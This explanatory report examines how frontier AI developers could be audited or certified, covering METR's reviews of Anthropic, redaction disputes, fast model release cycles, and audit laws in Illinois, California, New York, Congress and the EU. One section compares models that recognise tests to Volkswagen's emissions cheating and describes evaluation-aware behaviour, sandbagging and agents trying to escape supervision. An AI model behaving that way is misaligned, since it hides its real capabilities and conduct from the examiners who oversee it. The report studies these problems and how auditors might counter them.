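Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Pentagon's CMMC, which has 110 controls and a minimum score. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted set of audit criteria that was detailed enough to use. An examiner can measure how many hacking tasks a model completes, but nobody has settled which tasks to use, how many successes are too many, or how to estimate the chance of real harm from a score.

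The best-known standards leave these questions to the developer. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, explains how to organise the work of identifying, measuring and managing risks, but explicitly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. ISO 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages AI. Accredited certifiers already audit against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Like ISO 9001, the standard requires a company to have a process for assessing risks but lets the company decide which are acceptable.

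The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is more demanding. It asks developers of the most capable models to define measurable tiers of risk, explain in advance which tiers they would accept, and usually bring in independent evaluators. But the developers define the tiers, so two companies could both follow the code while accepting different levels of risk.

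The rules also differ in which harms they cover. According to Brundage and colleagues, California's and New York's frontier AI laws fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour. They leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the EU code covers in part.

One remedy is to write better criteria, drawing on laws, international standards and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. Brundage and colleagues want criteria that allow comparisons between companies and are hard to game. Writing them will take years, and they will need frequent revision.

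In the meantime, an examiner can check whether a developer's claims are true and supported by its evidence. METR has done this repeatedly with Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of the February report about AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. An examiner can therefore reject a company's argument even without an agreed limit on the risk itself.

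The method also works for thresholds that a company sets for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

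However, checking a company against its own claims rewards modest claims, because a developer that promises little is easy to certify. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. A certificate of this kind would be useful only if the claims were printed next to it, so that readers could see how much the company had promised.

### Systems that can tell they are being tested

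Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software detected the test from signals including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test it switched the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

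The official tests accurately measured the cars' emissions in the laboratory, but not on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and published their work in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the truth after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models.

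AI models can also show signs of recognising a test. Developers report this in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of this awareness. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to cheat, a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Training data contain many descriptions of AI tests, and a test scenario may look artificial.

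A model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and then act exactly as it would anywhere else, or it may behave better because it recognises the test. An examiner who sees a good result cannot tell from the test alone which of these happened. Ability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. Both behaviours make the model look safer than it is.

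The closest equivalent of a road test is observing how the system behaves in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors confirm that the company has deployed the same model they examined and, at higher assurance levels, monitor it continuously. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging. Secure testing environments would keep the developer from seeing the test questions and preparing the model for them.

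These remedies would help most with frequent behaviour. A diesel car pollutes on every journey, so a few drives were enough to expose the problem. The behaviour that worries AI researchers most, such as an agent trying to escape its supervisors, may be so rare in ordinary use that months of monitoring would miss it. Examiners should therefore report on the certificate how often the system showed signs of recognising the tests, so that readers can discount the results.

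### Evidence that the public cannot see

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is probably the best example so far of what an examiner can learn with deep access, and of how little of it the public may get to see. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and by how much. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to understand each model before the next one.

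METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on an agreed range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

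METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On one index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

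KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public version could not have found this.

But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's findings. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had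 to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

The redactions seem to have done the most harm where METR was least sure. Readers can examine the index of test scores themselves, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as new information arrived. Outside experts might have resolved some of that doubt if they had seen the evidence.

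Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that concerned METR. This is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. But a company with the same right to redact could remove the evidence behind a reassuring conclusion, and readers would be equally unable to check it.

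Redaction does not always matter this much. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those the report notes. The autumn study was probably harder to publish because competitors would like to know the reasons for fast research.

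Since October, Anthropic has offered METR better terms for a separate arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving METR's team access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware and office space. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover. Anthropic assigns evaluators to three tiers, and those on the lowest still need its approval to publish.

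Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets while still giving auditors the evidence they need. Auditors could work on company premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do when one company is buying another. The public could get a summary, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator got the full report. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as a financial auditor does when a client withholds important records. Researchers have also tried technology that lets an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

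Developers have some reason to be cautious about sharing secrets, because anyone who holds them becomes a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for models that were already public, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Findings that expire

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Over a year, that pace would give

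(4 ÷ 7) × 52 ≈ 30 models

or one about every 12 days. The estimate is rough, because seven weeks may have been an unusual burst. If the period ran from the first release to the fourth, it contained only three gaps, and the pace would be nearer 22 a year.

At 30 models a year, the model examined in a yearly audit would be the company's newest for less than two weeks. A model released at a random point in the year would wait six months on average for the next audit, and by then the company would have released about 15 more. Even a three-week AAL-1 examination would usually finish after the next model came out.

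Google could pay for an audit of every model. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, 30 AAL-1 audits would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. But at three weeks each, they would take 90 weeks of work, enough to occupy nearly two teams full-time with one developer. AAL-2 audits last months, so dozens would have to run at once.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report had the same difficulty. The review covered the models the company had on 15 July but came out on 5 November, by which time at least two more internal models had finished training.

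The validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues want attached to each finding would reduce this work. The conditions could specify the model's version, the filters around it and how customers access it. If a condition failed, the finding could drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it, instead of lapsing. Anthropic used a simple version of this in a 2025 report, where it argued that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low and that this assessment also covered future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument.

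Suppose an auditor's finding about one Google model also covers any new Google model that scores no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, runs behind the same filters and has no new tools. If 24 of the year's 30 models met these conditions, the auditor would need to review only the other six. At three weeks each, one team could finish in 18 weeks.

Brundage and colleagues would schedule the rest of the audit according to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. Large training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger reviews. Automated monitoring would cover what changes from day to day, such as filter settings.

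Deciding which changes matter is still an unsolved problem. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be before it counts, but nobody has agreed how much more capable a model must become before an old finding lapses. Small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review. If the developer decides which changes matter, auditors may not learn of an important one, just as key FAA engineers never learned during the certification of the 737 MAX that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Auditors with their own continuous monitoring could notice such a change themselves, but they would have only a little of it at AAL-2, and at AAL-1 they would depend on the company to tell them.

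## The laws that require or recognise outside audits of AI developers

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. Some governments are starting to require developers to give outsiders such access. Illinois will make the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has decided who may work as an AI auditor but does not require any developer to hire one. Congress has not passed any of the several bills its members have proposed. The European Union relies mostly on companies' own assessments, backed by a regulator that can fine them and take a model off the market. No law in force in any of these places requires a general-purpose frontier model to pass an outside examination before release.

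### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither state kept the audit clauses. Pritzker, quoted in the Daily Herald, blamed Congress and the president for leaving the matter to the states.

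The audit duty applies only to "large frontier developers", which have passed 10^26 training operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a developer that has raised billions from investors but sells little could train an extremely capable model without having to hire an auditor.

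A company has 90 days to hire an outside auditor after it becomes a large developer. If its revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and has until about 1 April to hire one.

The final text passed by the Illinois General Assembly sets a 2028 start date only for the safety framework and the audit. The other duties begin when the Act takes effect, on 1 January 2027 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

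| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large developers | 2027 |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used in-house, normally every three months | Large developers | 2027 |
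| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | 2028 |

From 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarise risk assessments made under their frameworks, but it does not require the frameworks themselves until a year later. This should cause little trouble, because California has required the same companies to publish a framework since January 2026.

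The Act requires developers to retain an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first audit reports may arrive well after the requirement takes effect.

### Compliance with the framework, not safety

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, model reports and public statements about risk. The auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's models are safe.

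The Act makes each developer describe how it sets its thresholds but does not say where they should be. Suppose two developers test their models on the same hacking tasks. One company's framework calls for extra safeguards once a model completes 20% of the tasks, and the other's does so at 60%. Each releases a model that completes 50%, without extra safeguards. The auditor should report that the first company deviated from its framework. The second company has complied with its own, although its model is just as dangerous.

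Parts of section 10 could require a more thorough audit than this. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real power. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who applied that rule strictly would have to test the company's claims about its models, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. But an auditor could also read the section narrowly and only compare the framework with some internal records. The Act gives little guidance on which reading is right.

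The audit doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents, because that duty is in a different section. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor might find an unreported one while checking that. But the law doesn't require the auditor to look for incidents that the company kept from the state. This is a strange omission, because California learned much about OpenAI's lost agents only after it demanded the records.

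TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that no national standards exist for such audits. The Act calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no generally accepted standards for frontier AI safety yet. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argued for putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs, and said Illinois could lead the nation by setting clear expectations.

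The law's design partly answers TechNet's objection, though urgency does not. An auditor doesn't need a national standard to check whether a company followed its own rules. The objection is stronger against the assessment of internal controls, where two competent auditors could use different criteria and reach different conclusions about the same company. MultiState points out that the 2028 date gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise.

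### Who audits in Illinois, and who reads the report

The developer chooses its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

These rules stop a developer from paying for a clean report directly. They do not remove the subtler incentive that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where auditors wanted the client to hire them again. Illinois does not approve auditors beforehand, assign them, rotate them or recheck their work, and the Act contains no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting work, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

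The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and keeping copies. These precautions make sense because thieves target AI companies, but an auditor without notes or copies would struggle to defend a finding later, and a second team would struggle to recheck it. The Act doesn't expressly mention testing the models or interviewing staff, so an audit at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose could probably satisfy it.

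The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, the methods and evidence, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Even officials who ask for the report get the redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to hold some, but the Act does not require the developer to hand one over. The developer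 must keep the full version while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit.

### What follows from a bad audit

The Act sets no penalty for a bad report in itself. The attorney general can sue a large developer for skipping the audit, breaking its own framework, making a misleading statement or failing to publish a required document. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act lets nobody else sue and gives no official the power to stop a model.

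The largest single penalty is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit could save about as much as it risked in fines. The company would probably worry more about the missing summary on its website, since journalists, customers and the attorney general could all see that it was missing.

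The registration rule has a similar weakness. A large developer that operates a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement faces a penalty of only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

The Act also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has designated. A designated document must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House accord of September 2026 would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary.

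### California: approving the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two connected laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets expert auditors apply for state approval, and AB 1405 requires a wider group of auditors to register. Neither law requires a developer to be audited.

SB 813 calls the approved auditors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The state will therefore approve these along with the organisation, so two IVOs could measure the same model differently.

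The agency must consider whether an applicant is competent, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates if the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an approval on grounds that include misleading audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. Working groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This lets the companies help shape the rules for the IVOs that assess them, although they also employ many of the people who understand the subject.

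The bill started out much closer to certification. Early drafts, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general approve private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators removed the certificate and the presumption.

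In the final law, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If a model helps a criminal empty someone's bank account and the victim sues the developer, the developer can cite the audit, but the court does not have to treat it as proof of care. The victim can argue that the audit was shallow, or that it found the weakness and the company ignored it. An audit therefore helps a careful developer but could hurt one that ignores the findings.

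According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear. The law requires the agency to set criteria for approving auditors, and until it publishes them, developers can't know which audits would count. An earlier draft would also have had a state commission develop standards for the assessments themselves.

The dropped presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates voluntarily, because a certificate would have partly protected them in court. It would also have given careless companies a strong reason to choose lenient certifiers. Given what happened with PIP and TRUSTe, the weaker version is probably safer for the public, though fewer companies are likely to volunteer.

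### California's registry

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must register before offering, selling or conducting such an audit in California, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure, according to Mondaq. Registration does not test the auditor's skill. The state will publish information about each auditor and give it a number to print on its advertisements. The public can report misconduct.

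The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not:

- take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity
- evaluate its own earlier work
- assign a person who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months
- seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit

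An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can join the company immediately after finishing the report, as long as the two did not discuss the job beforehand. This matters because the field is small and AI companies are among its most attractive employers.

Each report must describe the audit's limitations and say whether the company kept to its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the rules because the state's Board of Accountancy already supervises them, and the board would investigate complaints about them.

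Removal from California's registry could lose an auditor much of its business, since most of the leading American developers are based in the state. The Illinois law contains no threat to auditors as large. An auditor carrying out an Illinois audit of a Californian company would probably have to register in California from 2029, because the audit would cover much the same framework that California requires.

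### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which brings forward some of their deadlines. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required. It must set up the registry and begin registering auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because an executive order cannot change a statute. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide how firmly to hold the agency to the new dates.

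The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four possible changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers to carry out periodic audits
- having IVOs verify the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which IVOs would test regularly
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control

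Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier that included a kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That bill, SB 1047, would also have required yearly outside audits.

The agency published its recommendations in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to 16 November, and the governor announced it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the Stanford professor Rob Reich.

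The report proposes that the state write baseline standards and that licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) turn them into tests. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), independent testing would take place throughout training, development and deployment. Regulators would receive the IVOs' findings without redactions, which Illinois does not guarantee. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked the necessary skill.

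The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. People in the auditing business rarely say so publicly, and the remark fits what happened in Gujarat.

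The proposed shutdown power is the nearest thing in California to the FAA's authority to ground aircraft. Officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to lift it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and investigate afterwards. Other proposals would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

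None of this is binding, and California still has no power to shut down a model in this way. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026.

### Laws that require frameworks but no audits

California's SB 53, the model for the Illinois law, requires large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they can do so without hiring an auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Officials receive the incident reports and developers' assessments of risk from in-house models, but both are exempt from public records requests.

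*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose evidence about it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later. The report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, a gap that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex exposed.

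New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state has opened registration for them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, which may give New York some ability to check them without private auditors. Neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the Illinois audit (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Wilson Sonsini finds that the core duties in the three states are otherwise closely aligned, so one framework should serve for all three.

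Virginia has chosen to study independent verification, and Connecticut has chosen to pilot it. Neither measure requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

### Proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to a comparison that Transformer published that day. None would override stronger state laws.

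Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers, but its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The verifiers would be in much the same position as the auditors in Illinois, officially approved but without an official standard for deciding whether a developer passes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is strictly a licence rather than a certificate. It is the only one of the three built around the FAA's question about an airliner, whether the public should have the product at all. Google's pace of one model every few weeks would make this review difficult, as it would for any examiner. If a regulator took three months over each model, it would stop most releases, but in three days it could check very little.

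The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would not depend on developers' fees and would see models that the companies never release. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. The main risk is that officials would side with developers against their own evaluators, as the House inquiry found some FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

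### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with risky uses and for general-purpose models.

"High-risk" systems include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to run critical infrastructure. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which it does itself for most of these uses. A notified body must examine certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, unless the provider has fully applied official European standards. AI inside products that already need a notified body, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's existing procedure. Outside certification is therefore compulsory for a small part of the market, which does not include frontier models as such.

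These rules were due to apply from August 2026. EU legislators agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did so mainly because the technical standards and the bodies needed to apply them were not ready, which also happened with medical devices.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that could pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

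The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the code of practice, not the Act itself. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception will matter for as long as evaluators are scarce. Signatories also send the European Commission a report on each model's risks, so a regulator sees more than the public does. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show it in some other way.

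Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times the most that Illinois could seek for a first violation.

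The Commission therefore has more power over a frontier model than any American state, but it uses that power after release, and developers do not need its permission to release a model.

The table shows which measures require or provide for an audit, which provide for the approval of auditors, and which require a certificate or official approval before release.

| Measure | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
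|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit, every year | Law; audit duty starts in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Approval of auditors, voluntary | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Approval of auditors, by compulsory registration | Law; registry due by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 2029 |
| California's November recommendations | Audit and approval of auditors | Need legislation |
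| California SB 53 | None of the three | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None of the three | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Virginia and Connecticut | None of the three | A study and a pilot |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Approval of auditors | Bill |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Official approval needed for release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Audit, by government evaluators | Discussion draft |
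| EU rules for high-risk AI | Certificate needed for sale in a few categories; self-assessment for the rest | Law; main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Audit, as outside evaluation under a voluntary code | Law; enforceable since August 2026 |

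## The assessors, funding and powers that a frontier AI certificate would need

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California will soon begin approving auditors, but only a few hundred people now do anything like this work. Certifying a developer would be more demanding than auditing it, because someone would have to declare that the developer passes and be able to act when it fails.

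### Who could do the work today

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a handful of nonprofits and government institutes did nearly all the dedicated safety assessment of frontier AI, with "a few hundred" full-time staff in total. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had much less. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20 employees. In late November 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus its leadership and policy team. Most other evaluators get no more access to a model than an ordinary customer.

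METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from their employees who work on frontier AI, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack.

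Refusing the companies' money makes it harder to hire. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR competes directly with the AI laboratories for staff. As an example of the cost, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote audits, wanted $13 million for 14 staff over two years and had raised $7.5 million. The full budget comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

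AVERI's donors include employees of frontier AI companies, though METR rules out such donations. They also include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, and Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813. Gillian Hadfield, who advised California on its November recommendations, also advises AVERI. The field is so small that the people designing the rules, funding the assessors and hoping to sell the services overlap a good deal, though none of this is improper.

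### An audit without a profession

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist", because no board admits or disciplines auditors. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but would have to learn about frontier models. Specialist laboratories know the models but run tests rather than attest to compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers.

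The Malackowskis say that the law forbids those relationships. This overstates the law, which forbids a financial interest, because an assessor can do research with a company without having one. It is less clear whether $400,000 of free credits would count as a financial interest. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would gain from the profession they are calling for. The trade association NetChoice, which opposed the bill, drew a harsher conclusion from the same gap. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the requirement impossible to meet and asked legislators to remove it, or at least to study first whether qualified auditors could exist by 2028.

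Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the big international accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of firm, with one lead auditor taking responsibility for the whole report and subcontracting the specialised parts. They also suggest that academics could train as auditors and work part-time. UK AISI (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

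A rough count supports Didech. If the law covers ten developers and each audit takes six people half a year, the audits would need 30 person-years of work annually, about a tenth of what a field of 300 people could supply. The Pentagon's scheme ran short of assessors because it had about 100,000 companies to certify, a much larger task than auditing ten developers.

Many of the 300 work for governments, and many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that a private firm would audit, so the number of independent assessors may be smaller. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it, since excluding them all could leave too few experts. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest clients, because a small firm that publishes a bad finding could be sued for far more than its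 fee. Brundage and colleagues therefore want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

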